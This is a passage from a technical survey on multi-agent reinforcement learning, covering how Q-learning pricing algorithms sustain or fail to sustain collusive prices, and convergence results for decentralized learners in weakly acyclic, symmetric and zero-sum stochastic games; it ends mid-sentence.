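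Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired frozen learners from different training runs. The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, and it fell as far when both learners came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had earlier found that such pairs returned to Nash prices on average in a version with 20 prices. In the 2020 experiment, re-paired learners could continue to learn but not explore. Their profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

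The original pairs may still have been colluding, because an equilibrium requires each policy to be a best response only to its own partner's policy. Two players who have learned different equilibria will often fail to coordinate. The result matters for firms that train their algorithms separately before using them. The algorithms' training in keeping prices high would be of little use at first, and they would have to learn again at the firms' expense.

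### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues call high prices genuine collusion if learners keep them up because they expect price cuts to bring retaliation, and spurious if learners miss a chance to earn more. In their reply, they traced the spurious cases that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found to how the learners explored. The Q-values started far too high, so the learners tried each price until its Q-value fell below another's, instead of exploring at random.

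To compare the two methods, Calvano and colleagues used a market in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers, the unit cost is 1 and customers pay at most 2. Without memory, learners that explored at random converged to a price of 1.07, the lowest on the grid above cost, while those with inflated starting values converged to much higher prices. With one round of memory, random exploration led to competitive prices at low discount factors and more than 80% of monopoly profits at high ones. Inflated starting values led to high prices even when the discount factor was close to 0, too low for punishment to matter.

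The effect of the discount factor is good but not conclusive evidence that something other than a simple mistake keeps prices high, because the discount factor also affects how Q-values change. Calvano and colleagues noted in 2020 that it alters the effective speed of learning. Xu and Zhao found that a lower discount factor made cooperation rarer even between learners without memory, which cannot punish.

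By these definitions, the learners in the 2026 audit fall between genuine and spurious collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence incomplete, which seems fair. The price war makes the most obvious deviation, a one-round price cut, unprofitable, but the best deviation plan is still profitable, so the high prices are not an equilibrium.

The number of prices also matters. Den Boer and colleagues reduced the market to two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price, which turns it into a prisoner's dilemma with four states. They could then compute every equilibrium. At a discount factor of 0.95, 41% of pairs ended at win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% at grim trigger and 3.6% at always defect. About 53% did not end at an equilibrium, although many of these pairs may have charged high prices. So with two prices, learners quite often reach a cooperative equilibrium like those in the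 prisoner's dilemma results.

In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Timo Klein let two Q-learners take turns setting prices. They could converge to collusive equilibria when there were few prices to choose from, but with more prices they increasingly ended in cycles in which the two sellers charged different prices, still above the competitive level. In the audit, with training fixed at two million rounds, the index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit gain of about 37% if both sellers charge the same price. Calvano and colleagues found a gain of 70% with 100 prices, but they trained until the policies were stable, so the length of training probably explains part of the fall.

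In a theoretical analysis, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) identifies three kinds of policies that let Q-learners keep prices high: grim trigger, policies that respond to higher past prices with higher prices, and naive collusion, which involves no punishment. Naive collusion is a Nash equilibrium only if the high price is already an equilibrium of the stage game. The paper also reports that Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration, which agrees with the audit's explanation.

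### Would a firm want such a learner?

Den Boer and colleagues object that even genuine collusion of this kind would not benefit the firms. No cooperative equilibrium exists while the learners explore a lot. In the two-price market, win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only when the exploration rate falls below 0.29, which took about 12,300 rounds in their simulations. Both learners must then discover it at nearly the same time. With 15 prices and exploration that faded more slowly, Calvano and colleagues' learners typically needed between 400,000 rounds and several million.

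A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 per round gives 99.4% of its total weight to the first 100 rounds, so it would gain almost nothing from prices that rise after half a million rounds, and it would lose money by setting random prices in the meantime. In the final version of *Artificial Collusion* (Management Science, 2026), den Boer and colleagues conclude that the learners reach collusive equilibria too slowly to matter for the firm's objective. They also report that the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed Q-learning. Both firms would also have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which suggests to them that the firms would need an explicit agreement.

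This objection is about the learning rule, which can be a poor choice for each firm even if the final policies are in equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged that the time scale was an open problem and suggested training algorithms in simulation before using them, but their own results with re-paired learners suggest this would be of limited help. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also notes that there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

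### Faster and deeper learners

Learning with a Q-table is slow because each round updates only one entry. Neural networks can learn about many similar prices at once, and Hettich (2021) showed that deep Q-networks raise prices faster than tables do. According to the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), when Hettich matched a deep Q-network with an ordinary Q-learner, the network exploited the Q-learner and the two did not collude. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) also found prices above the competitive level with deep Q-networks and with PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2025) extended such results to sellers with limited stock and a final selling date, as in airline ticketing.

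*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on speed. Frick used soft actor-critic learners in the same market as the 2020 experiment. Each learner trains one network to estimate values and another to choose any price in a range, and it explores more where its estimates are less certain. Some pairs settled on high prices within about 50,000 rounds. If prices change once an hour, that is about six years, compared with more than a century for a million rounds.

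Frick reports that learned punishments made one-round deviations unprofitable in 36% of the cases tested. In the others, the gain from deviating was typically a few hundredths of a percent. Frick infers from the unprofitable deviations that the high prices are mutual best responses. The audit of Q-learners gives reason to doubt this, because 92% of its pairs passed a one-round test and almost none passed the full one. Deep learners might do better, since they generalise to prices they have rarely tried, but a one-round test cannot show whether they do. Their prices are continuous, so the problem cannot be solved exactly by listing every state, as it can with a table. One could instead train a new learner against the frozen rival and measure how much more it earns, though this gives only a lower limit on the possible gain.

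Which remedies make sense depends on what keeps prices high. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, assume that Q-learners keep prices high by threatening retaliation, and they lower a learner's reward when its behaviour depends on whether the rival has just defected. Their method considerably reduced collusion in two kinds of markets, and also with deep Q-networks. But a second component of the method steers learners towards competitive prices, so its success does not show that the threat of retaliation was keeping prices high. If prices stay high because the learners never try profitable plans, letting them explore longer or pairing them with new rivals addresses the cause more directly, although in the 2020 experiment re-paired learners returned to high prices within tens of thousands of rounds.

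## Learners that hold their policies fixed for long phases

The pricing learners had almost stopped exploring by the time their rivals became predictable. Learners can avoid this by holding their policies fixed for a long phase, experimenting throughout it, and changing policy only at the end. During a phase, each learner faces a nearly fixed opponent, so its problem is almost an MDP. Arslan and Yüksel (2015) built a version of Q-learning on this idea in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* and proved that it reaches an equilibrium in a large class of games.

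Their proof covers stochastic games, in which the state changes with the players' actions and determines the next round's payoffs. A repeated game whose players remember the last round is a special case. Each learner observes the state and its own actions and payoffs, and need not know that other players exist.

### One phase of the algorithm

Each learner enters a phase with a baseline policy, which assigns one action to every state. It then takes these steps:

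1. In every round, it plays the baseline action with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε.
2. After every round, it makes the usual Q-learning update. The learning rates start again from their initial values in each phase.
3. At the end of the phase, it lists every deterministic policy whose actions all have Q-values within a small tolerance of the best one. These are its learned best replies.
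4. If its baseline is on the list, it keeps it. If not, it still keeps it with probability λ, and otherwise switches to a random policy from the list.

The probability λ is called inertia. An epsilon-greedy learner changes its behaviour as soon as a different action has the highest Q-value, whereas these learners' Q-values affect their baselines only once per phase.

### Games in which best replies lead to an equilibrium

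Even if every learner finds its best reply in every phase, the players may keep changing policies forever. Whether they can settle depends on where best replies lead. Suppose each player has a deterministic policy. A player makes a strict best reply when it switches to a deterministic policy that is best against the others' policies from every starting state and better than its old policy from at least one. In a strict best-reply path, players make such switches one at a time. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every combination of deterministic policies, some strict best-reply path leads to an equilibrium in deterministic policies.

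In the earlier game, two players without memory each earn 1 if they choose the same action, A or B, and 0 otherwise. When their actions differ, either player can switch and reach an equilibrium, so the game is weakly acyclic. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic, because it has no deterministic equilibrium and best replies cycle through its four action combinations forever.

A weakly acyclic game may contain cycles, as long as some path leads out of each one. The class includes all common-interest games with finitely many states and actions, and some zero-sum games. Some such restriction is hard to avoid. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) points out that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in one-shot games, so theorists expect no fast method to work for all such games.

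In some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, a single individual best-response graph describes both players. Martucci and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Meylahn that such a game is weakly acyclic if and only if the graph has no cycle of three or more policies. A cycle of two is allowed because the two policies are best replies to each other and so form an equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors is not weakly acyclic, since paper is the best reply to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. The prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory is weakly acyclic at γ = 0.9, because best replies lead from each of the 16 policies to always defect, grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift.

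### Why inertia helps

If the players in the game with actions A and B start with different actions and always switch to their best reply, they swap actions after every phase and never match, as can happen under fictitious play. Taking turns would solve this, but the players would have to agree on the order in advance.

With λ = 0.5, each player switches with probability one half. Half the time, exactly one player switches, which puts them in equilibrium. If both or neither switch, they try again after the next phase. The probability that they still miscoordinate after ten phases is about one in a thousand.

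The same argument works in any weakly acyclic game. Let L be the largest number of switches that the shortest path to an equilibrium can require. Inertia gives every switch on the path some chance of happening while all other players stay put, so from any starting point the players reach an equilibrium within L phases with a probability above zero. Once there, nobody wants to switch. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*, show that this probability is at least

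$$\hat p=\left(\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\lambda^{N-1}}{|\Pi|}\right)^{L}$$

if N players have the same inertia and |Π| deterministic policies each. After nL phases, the probability of not having reached an equilibrium is at most (1 − p̂)ⁿ. For the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, λ = 0.5 and L = 4, so p̂ is about one in 17 million. The bound is very cautious, since even from the pair of policies farthest from an equilibrium, the true probability is at least one in 16.

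Inertia does not lead players to a good equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9 and very little exploration, best replies lead to always defect when they start from 13 of the 16 policies. Two players who learn their best replies exactly and start from random policies therefore end up at always defect in 81% of cases. Under the same conditions, Meylahn and Schäfer's criterion favours win-stay, lose-shift for learners that update continually. Giving each learner a fixed opponent can therefore make cooperation less likely.

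### The convergence theorem

Arslan and Yüksel's theorem applies to weakly acyclic games under two further conditions. Some sequence of joint actions must lead from every state to every other state with positive probability, so that exploration can reach all of them. The tolerance and the exploration rate must be positive but below thresholds that depend on the game. The learning rates also have to satisfy Watkins and Dayan's two conditions. The theorem then has three parts:

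- For any target probability below 1, there is a phase length above which the learners' baselines are in equilibrium with at least that probability in every sufficiently late phase.
- If the phases grow without limit, this probability goes to 1.
- If the phases grow fast enough, the baselines converge to a single equilibrium with probability 1.

If phases have constant length, the learners can never be certain to stay at an equilibrium, because an unlucky phase can give one of them wrong estimates. Suppose that in the game with actions A and B, all estimates are good enough in 99% of phases. In each phase, a pair in equilibrium then stays there with probability at least 0.99, and a pair outside it reaches it with probability at least 0.495. The long-run probability of being in equilibrium is therefore at least 98%. To make equilibrium certain in the long run, the phases must grow so quickly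 that only finitely many of them produce wrong estimates.

Arslan and Yüksel also give a variant in which each learner uses the phase to compare its baseline policy with one randomly chosen alternative. If the alternative is better, the learner switches to it, subject to inertia, even if it is not the best reply. This variant converges in a larger class of games because learners can escape a cycle of best replies by switching to a policy that improves their payoff without being a best reply.

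### Errors from the other players' random actions

The others' policies are not quite fixed during a phase, because everyone explores. A learner therefore finds the best reply to the baselines with random actions mixed in, when it needs the best reply to the baselines alone. Arslan and Yüksel bound the difference between the two sets of Q-values. If all N players explore at rate ε, it is at most

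$$\frac{\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^{N-1}\right]\Gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The bracketed term is the probability that at least one other player acts at random in a given round. Γ is the most that such randomness can change the payoff of one round plus the discounted value of the next state. Dividing by 1 − γ sums the effect over all later rounds.

In the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory and γ = 0.9, Γ is 12.75. The worst case is an opponent that always repeats its own last action. Against this opponent, a learner that always defects earns 35 if the opponent is cooperating and 10 if it is defecting, so one random action by the opponent can reduce the learner's payoff by 25. The bound on the error is 127.5ε. The smallest difference between the values of two actions, over all states and opponents, is 0.5. At the best choice of tolerance, the theorem requires the error to stay below a quarter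 of this difference, which the bound guarantees only if ε is below 0.001.

Much higher exploration rates than the bound allows can work in practice, because the bound includes errors that leave the order of the actions unchanged. Against a player that always defects, exploring at ε = 0.1 raises the learner's value of defecting from 10 to 11.25. This is a large error, but the value of cooperating rises by about as much, so the gap between the two actions only shrinks from 1 to 0.975.

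Martucci and colleagues avoid the mismatch by defining equilibrium over epsilon-greedy policies only. They prove that their algorithm converges to such an equilibrium if the game is weakly acyclic under best replies within that set of policies.

### How long a phase has to be

Arslan and Yüksel prove that a sufficient phase length exists but do not calculate it. Gao and colleagues do, which they describe as the first result of this kind for general games with many players and no last round. Apart from a constant and two logarithmic factors, a phase must last at least

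$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left[\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^5x^2}+\frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

rounds. Here x is the required accuracy of the Q-values, and t_mix is the number of rounds that play needs to forget its starting state. The frequency of the rarest combination of state and action is μ. It matters most, because the learner has to try even that combination many times.

Gao and colleagues show that μ is at least κ(ε/A)^(NH+1), where A is the number of actions. Some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other in H rounds, and κ is the lowest probability that the best such sequence succeeds. The exponent grows with N, the number of players, because some states occur only if several players explore at once.

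In the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, κ = H = 1. If both players' policies are to always defect, a learner can try cooperating after mutual cooperation only when both players cooperate at random in one round and the learner does so again in the next. This has a probability of (ε/2)³. At the exploration rate the theorem sets for γ = 0.9, about 0.00025, it happens once in 540 billion rounds. The required phase length is about 10²¹ rounds, which would take over 30,000 years to simulate at a billion rounds per second.

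Arslan and Yüksel's own simulation needed far less. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. The state is a noisy signal of whether both players cooperated in the last round, and it is correct with probability 0.7. When the players are patient, the game has two equilibria, one in which both always defect and one in which both cooperate whenever the signal indicates mutual cooperation. Arslan and Yüksel ran the learners from all 16 pairs of starting policies for 1,000 policy updates, with an exploration rate of 0.1, alongside a process that always used exact best replies.

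| Rounds per phase | Time in equilibrium | Time with the same policies as the exact process |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 69% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

Noise in the signal probably explains much of this speed. Because the signal is wrong 30% of the time, both states occur often whatever the players do, and even the rarest combination of state and action comes up about once in 67 rounds. With an exact record of the last round, the rarest combination could come up as seldom as once in 8,000 rounds at the same exploration rate. In the pricing market with 15 prices, it would come up once in 3.4 million rounds.

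With short phases of 1,000 rounds, the learners were almost always in equilibrium, but their policies matched those of the exact process only 69% of the time (last column of the table). Estimation errors often determined which of the two equilibria they reached.

### Players without a common clock

The players in the original algorithm do not communicate, but they all start and end their phases in the same rounds. Independent firms would have little reason to share such a schedule and could hardly do so by accident. If each phase lasted 1,000 rounds and prices changed every hour, each firm would also have to keep its policy for six weeks, whatever its rival did. Den Boer and colleagues thought pricing firms would need an explicit agreement to use a common start date and settings, which is a similar requirement.

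If players' phases are not aligned, a rival may change its baseline policy during a learner's phase, and the learner's Q-values then mix experience against two different policies. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) extends the convergence result to phases whose lengths differ from player to player. In a simulation, two players had to choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. Each drew the length of every phase at random between 5,000 and 15,000 rounds. After about 40,000 rounds, the players were in equilibrium in more than 98% of trials.

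These learners used a constant learning rate of 0.08. After 100 updates of a Q-value, everything before them has a weight of only 0.02%, so the rival's old policy soon has little effect on the estimates. Staggered phases may also help with coordination, because players who switch at different times can't keep swapping actions with each other, as the two players choosing between A and B did.

The learners still hold their policies fixed for thousands of rounds. If one of them revised its policy every few rounds, the others would again have to learn against a changing policy. The results in the next section, on learners that never hold their policies fixed, assume more structure in the game.

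### Better equilibria and more games

Phased learners stop at the first equilibrium they reach, even in a common-interest game where another equilibrium would be better for everyone. In *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) report that in earlier work they modified the algorithm for such games so that learners reach the best joint policy with high probability.

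Yongacoglu and colleagues' 2021 paper covers games that need not be weakly acyclic. A player is satisfied if it could gain at most a small amount by changing its policy. Along a satisficing path, satisfied players keep their policies, while unsatisfied players may switch to any policy, including one that is worse for them. Policies may be random. The paper proves that in every two-player game, and in every symmetric game with more players, such a path leads from any starting point to an approximate equilibrium.

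Matching pennies has such a path, although best replies cycle in that game. Suppose both players always choose heads, so the mismatcher loses every round. The mismatcher is unsatisfied and switches to choosing heads 40% of the time. Both players are now unsatisfied, because the matcher would do better with tails and the mismatcher would do better by always choosing tails. Both may then switch to any policy, so they may each start choosing heads half of the time, which is the equilibrium.

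In a symmetric game, players who share a policy are either all satisfied or all unsatisfied. The proof therefore builds a group of players with a common policy. If the group is satisfied, an unsatisfied outsider joins it by copying its policy. If the group is unsatisfied, all its members copy some outsider. The group keeps growing until play is in equilibrium or everyone has the same unsatisfactory policy. In the second case, all the players can switch to an equilibrium at once.

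Yongacoglu and colleagues use this result to build a learning algorithm for symmetric games. Players evaluate their policies in phases, and an unsatisfied player sometimes chooses its next policy at random from a finite grid. If all players use the algorithm, they reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability, but the search can be extremely slow. With four states and 11 possible probabilities of cooperating in each, a player has 14,641 policies, and two players who choose at random hit a particular pair about once in 214 million attempts.

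### Testing beliefs about a fixed opponent

In the results so far, the players' starting policies and chance determine which equilibrium they reach. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study learners whose way of exploring determines the equilibrium. These learners are not independent in this report's sense, because each holds an explicit belief about the others' policies, in effect a fictitious opponent, and checks whether the others actually play that way.

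In each phase, a learner plays a smoothed best response to its belief and collects observations of the others, which may be noisy. At the end, with some fixed probability, it runs a statistical test of whether the belief is close to the policies that the others actually used. If the test rejects the belief, the learner draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the learner still replaces it with probability

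$$\xi^{\,f(V)}$$

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1, V is the discounted payoff that the learner expects under its belief, and f is an increasing function. Learners who expect more are therefore less likely to explore.

Wang and Wu prove which outcomes take up almost all phases as ξ goes to zero. In these outcomes everyone's belief is approximately right, so the policies form an approximate equilibrium. Among all outcomes with this property, they are the ones where the lowest f(V) of any player is highest. The player with the lowest f(V) is the most likely to explore and disrupt the outcome, so an outcome lasts longest when that player's f(V) is as high as possible.

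In the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, f(V) = V and ξ = 0.8, players who always defect expect a discounted payoff of 10 each and replace a belief that passes the test 11% of the time. Players who always cooperate under win-stay, lose-shift expect 30 each and replace such a belief only 0.1% of the time. The lopsided folk-theorem outcome is also less durable than mutual cooperation, because player 1 averages 1.5 a round and so expects only 15. If the players use different functions f, the outcome can favour one of them, because a player who explores more readily needs a higher payoff to stay.

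Wang and Wu apply the theorem to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Firms remember a number of past rounds and observe everyone's output with some noise. The stage game must have an equilibrium in which each firm would lose by changing its output, and some other combination of outputs must give every firm a higher profit. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe output accurately enough, the learning parameters can be chosen so that in every long-run outcome even the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit in that equilibrium. If the firms also have identical costs and the benchmark equilibrium is symmetric, profits can come arbitrarily close to those in the best symmetric outcome, which may be the monopoly outcome.

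The proof constructs an equilibrium in which firms restrict output and respond to a deviation by returning to the competitive output for a fixed number of rounds. Competing in every round is also an equilibrium, but the learners leave it more readily. Longer memory never lowers the selected value of f(V) for the worst-off player, since a firm can always ignore the extra rounds.

Wang and Wu call collusion inevitable under these conditions, and their theorem supports the word. But the conditions include a rule that makes players with high payoffs less likely to explore, and the theorem does not show that a firm would want to adopt that rule. The firms also need a model of the market, phases that start together, and the ability to restart the game during a phase to test behaviour in its opening rounds. Wang and Wu acknowledge these requirements and leave decentralised versions for future work.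 The theorem describes the limit in which exploration and testing errors vanish, so it does not establish how long firms would take to reach the collusive outcome.

### Large populations in a steady state

Learners in a large population can also face a fixed environment without holding their own policies fixed. Suppose each player meets a new opponent in every round, drawn at random from the population, and everyone is learning. Individuals change their behaviour, but new players keep replacing old ones, so the share of the population that behaves in each way can stay constant. A learner then has the same chance of meeting each behaviour in every round, so it is correct to treat the opponent as fixed.

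Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, analyse such steady states. The stage game may have several moves, and players know its rules and payoffs but not how their opponents behave. They start with a prior belief, observe what happens in their own matches, and choose the experiments that maximise their expected discounted payoff. Each player survives each round with a fixed probability, and newcomers replace those who leave. Fudenberg and He prove that as players become more patient and live longer, steady-state play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

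In 1993, Fudenberg and Levine proved a similar result for lifetimes that grow sufficiently faster than patience, so that most players have little left to learn. The new theorem holds whichever grows faster. The main difficulty is that players' patience changes the behaviour that each player is trying to learn about. Fudenberg and He therefore show that the loss from not knowing the others' behaviour becomes small for all possible behaviour at once.

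One of their examples shows why patience matters. Commuters choose between two routes. Route B takes, say, half an hour, and route A causes an hour's delay with a probability equal to the share of commuters who use it. Newcomers expect a 75% chance of delay on A. If their discount factor, which includes the chance of leaving, is below 1/3, nobody ever tries A, so nobody discovers that the empty road has no delays. The commuters' environment is stationary, but their play is not a Nash equilibrium, for the same reason that the pricing learners missed profitable plans. As commuters become more patient, the share on A approaches one half, where the two routes are equally good.

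The result requires priors that do not link the different parts of an opponent's behaviour too strongly. Fudenberg and He construct a three-player game in which priors that break this condition support a non-equilibrium outcome at every level of patience and every lifetime. Their theorem also describes only populations already in a steady state, and does not show that other populations will reach one. It assumes ideal Bayesian learners, so it does not cover Q-learners.

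Random matching also prevents players from rewarding or punishing each other. A player who defects will almost certainly never meet the same opponent again, so in the prisoner's dilemma the population approaches mutual defection no matter how patient the players are. Two phased learners who play each other repeatedly can cooperate in equilibrium because each one's state includes the other's action in the last round.

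## Zero-sum games with changing states

In matching pennies, the payoffs stay the same in every round, so a learner only has to adapt to a changing opponent. In a stochastic game, a learner must also estimate the value of the state each action leads to, which depends on how the opponent will play there. As the opponent learns, these estimates shift, and so do the payoffs of the stage game the learner seems to be playing. Phased learners avoid this by freezing their policies during each phase, but they settle only on deterministic policies, and many zero-sum games have no deterministic equilibrium.

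### A stage game with moving payoffs

Suppose two players play matching pennies for a stake of 1 in state A. If both choose heads, they move to state B for one round, where the matcher wins 3 from the mismatcher whatever either player does, and then return to A. After any other pair of actions they stay in A. The discount factor is 0.75.

If each player i attaches a value vⁱ(s) to every state s, the players in effect face a stage game in each state with the payoffs

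$$Q^i(s,a,b)=u^i(s,a,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[v^i(s')\big],$$

where a and b are the two players' actions, u is the immediate payoff, and the last term is the discounted average value of the next state s′. Lloyd Shapley, who introduced stochastic games in 1953, showed how to find the equilibrium values of a zero-sum game. One starts with any values, solves the stage game in every state, takes the equilibrium payoffs as the new values, and repeats. Each repetition shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. In the example, the matcher's values develop as follows, and the mismatcher's are the same with the opposite sign.

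| Repetitions | Value of A | Value of B | Heads in A, in the equilibrium of the resulting stage game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 3 | 33.4% |
| Limit | 1.33 | 4 | 33.3% |

The equilibrium in one state depends on how much the players value the states that can follow. Shapley's procedure computes those values from knowledge of the whole game, but independent learners have to reach them from their own payoffs.

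### Fast action values and slow state values

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, extend individual Q-learning to this setting. Each learner sees the state, its own actions and its own payoffs, and need not know that it has an opponent. It stores a value q(s,a) for each of its actions in each state and, separately, a value v(s) for each state. In state s it plays the smoothed best response π to its action values, with temperature τ. After receiving the payoff r and seeing the next state s′, it makes two updates:

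$$q(s,a)\leftarrow q(s,a)+\min\Big\{1,\frac{\alpha_c}{\pi(a\mid s)}\Big\}\,[\,r+\gamma v(s')-q(s,a)\,]$$

$$v(s)\leftarrow v(s)+\beta_c\Big[\sum_b\pi(b\mid s)\,q(s,b)-v(s)\Big]$$

Here c is the number of visits to s so far. As in the stage game, dividing by the action's probability makes all action values move at the same expected rate. An ordinary Q-learner would use the highest current Q-value in s′ instead of v(s′), so any change in that Q-value would immediately affect the values in the states that lead to s′. Since v changes slowly, the learner plays an almost fixed stage game in each state, and its action values have time to adjust to the rival.

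The rates α_c must meet Watkins and Dayan's two conditions, and β_c must go to zero but have an infinite sum. β_c must also shrink enough faster than α_c to allow for states that come up less often than others. The rates α_c = c^(−0.6) and β_c = 1/c satisfy these conditions. After a million visits to a state, α_c is about 0.00025 and β_c is 0.000001.

The temperature must never rise and must change slowly compared with α_c. If it levels off above zero, the theorem requires only that some sequence of actions can lead from each state to every other. If it goes to zero, it can fall no faster than about 1/log c, since otherwise dividing by small probabilities makes the updates too noisy. In that case, the game must also be able to reach every state whatever the players do. The example violates this stronger condition, because a matcher that never plays heads keeps the game in A forever.

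### When both players expect to win

The main obstacle in the proof is that the two learners' value estimates may not sum to zero, even though the payoffs do. Each learner estimates what it would earn by playing a near-best response to its rival. Suppose that in matching pennies, each player's estimates reflect a rival that plays heads 60% of the time. The matcher then prefers heads and the mismatcher prefers tails. Each expects to win 0.2 a round on average, so their expectations sum to 0.4 instead of zero.

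If the players store these expectations as state values, the stage game in any state that leads there is no longer zero-sum. At γ = 0.75, the two players' payoffs for the same pair of actions can sum to as much as 0.3. The convergence results for zero-sum games no longer apply, and the learners may cycle. By Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem on uncoupled dynamics, no rule of the kind they study could prevent such failures in every game.

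Ozdaglar and colleagues explain the solution for players who best respond exactly. Fix the state values, as the slow learning rate roughly allows, and consider one state. Let m be the largest absolute value, over all pairs of actions, of the sum of the two players' payoffs in its stage game. Let V be the sum of the players' best-response payoffs against each other's average play. With a* denoting the current pair of best responses, Harris's argument for fictitious play gives

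$$\frac{dV}{dt}=Q^1(s,a^*)+Q^2(s,a^*)-V\le m-V.$$

In a zero-sum game m is 0 and V goes to zero. Here V falls until it is at most about m, and it can never be below −m. The immediate payoffs cancel, so m comes only from the values of the next states:

$$m\le\gamma\max_{s'}\,|v^1(s')+v^2(s')|.$$

The sum of the two players' values in each state therefore moves towards a target that is at most γ times the largest such sum in any state. In the example, a sum of 0.4 produces targets of at most 0.3, then 0.225, so the stage games become zero-sum as the players learn.

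The full proof in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* replaces m with λm, where λ is slightly larger than 1, so that V keeps strictly decreasing until it is below the limit. The sums still shrink if λγ is below 1. The proof also adds a term for the randomness of smoothed best responses, which is why some error remains if the temperature stays positive.

As in one-shot games, a learner's action values may not match the payoffs against any policy its rival could play. The proof therefore uses a weighted average of the rival's past policies in each state, and shows that the gap between the learner's action values and the payoffs against this average goes to zero. In the limit, the learner acts as if it faced a fictitious opponent playing this average. Because the stage games are by then nearly zero-sum, average play approaches their equilibria, and the slow update of v becomes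 Shapley's procedure with small errors.

### What the theorem guarantees

If the temperature goes to zero under the conditions above, both players' value estimates converge with probability 1 to the equilibrium values of the stochastic game. If it levels off at τ, the long-run error in the estimates is at most

$$\tau\,\log\!\big(|A^1||A^2|\big)\,\frac{3-\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

for λ close to 1, where |A¹| and |A²| are the numbers of actions in the state where their product is largest. In the example with τ = 0.01, the limit on the error is 0.5, compared with equilibrium values of 1.33 and 4. The last factor is 36 at γ = 0.75 and 820 at γ = 0.95, so the guarantee is much weaker for patient players.

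The theorem also covers policies, but only their weighted averages over time. These averages approach an exact or approximate equilibrium, depending on the temperature. The bound for them is looser. In the example with τ = 0.01, it still allows a player to gain 6.9 by deviating, more than five times the equilibrium value of state A.

Sayin and colleagues simulated random games with five states, three actions per player and γ = 0.6, and the value estimates came close to the equilibrium values in 20 runs. These simulations cannot test the exact limit. In the version where the temperature goes to zero, it starts at 0.07 and is still about 0.066 after a million visits to a state. By their formula, halving it would take about 10⁹⁸ visits. They also used learning rates α_c = c^(−0.9) and β_c = 1/c, so after a million visits the slow rate was still a quarter of the fast one. The learners did well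 with the two rates much closer together than they eventually become under the theorem's conditions, but the theorem does not cover how long learning takes.

Sayin and colleagues describe their learning rule as rational and convergent, the two properties that Bowling and Veloso proposed. If the rival settles on a stationary policy that gives every action some probability, the learner's value estimates and average policy approach those of a best response. If both players use the rule in a zero-sum game, they approach an equilibrium. With a positive temperature, both properties hold only approximately. Neither guarantee covers a rival that keeps adapting by some other rule.

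### Players who see each other's actions

Ozdaglar and colleagues also describe fictitious play for stochastic games. In each state, each player forms a belief about the rival's policy from the actions it has seen there, and plays a best response to that belief. It updates these beliefs faster than its estimates of Q(s,a,b). If the players know their own payoffs and the transition probabilities, and every state keeps recurring, their beliefs converge to a stationary equilibrium with probability 1. The convergence is exact because the players do not need to randomise in order to learn.

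If a learner sees its rival's actions, its estimates always correspond to some rival policy. The two players' values still need not sum to zero, because each player computes its own. In a continuous-time version by Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020), the players share one estimate of future value, which makes every stage game zero-sum from the start but means the players are no longer independent.

If players see each other's actions but have to learn payoffs and transitions from experience, they must also explore. Ozdaglar and colleagues give an error bound for this case proportional to the exploration rate, so observing each other's actions does not by itself make convergence exact.

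### Common-interest games

In common-interest stochastic games, the players' values need not sum to zero, but different equilibria can have different values. Shapley's procedure then has no unique solution to converge to, and repeating it need not reduce the errors. In *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller*, Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022) proved that the same kind of fictitious play converges in common-interest games where one player alone controls the transitions between states.

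Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, remove both the single controller and the need to see other players' actions. Their learners store a policy, called the actor, in addition to action values and state values, which they call the fast and the slow critic. In every round the policy moves a small step towards an epsilon-greedy best response to the action values:

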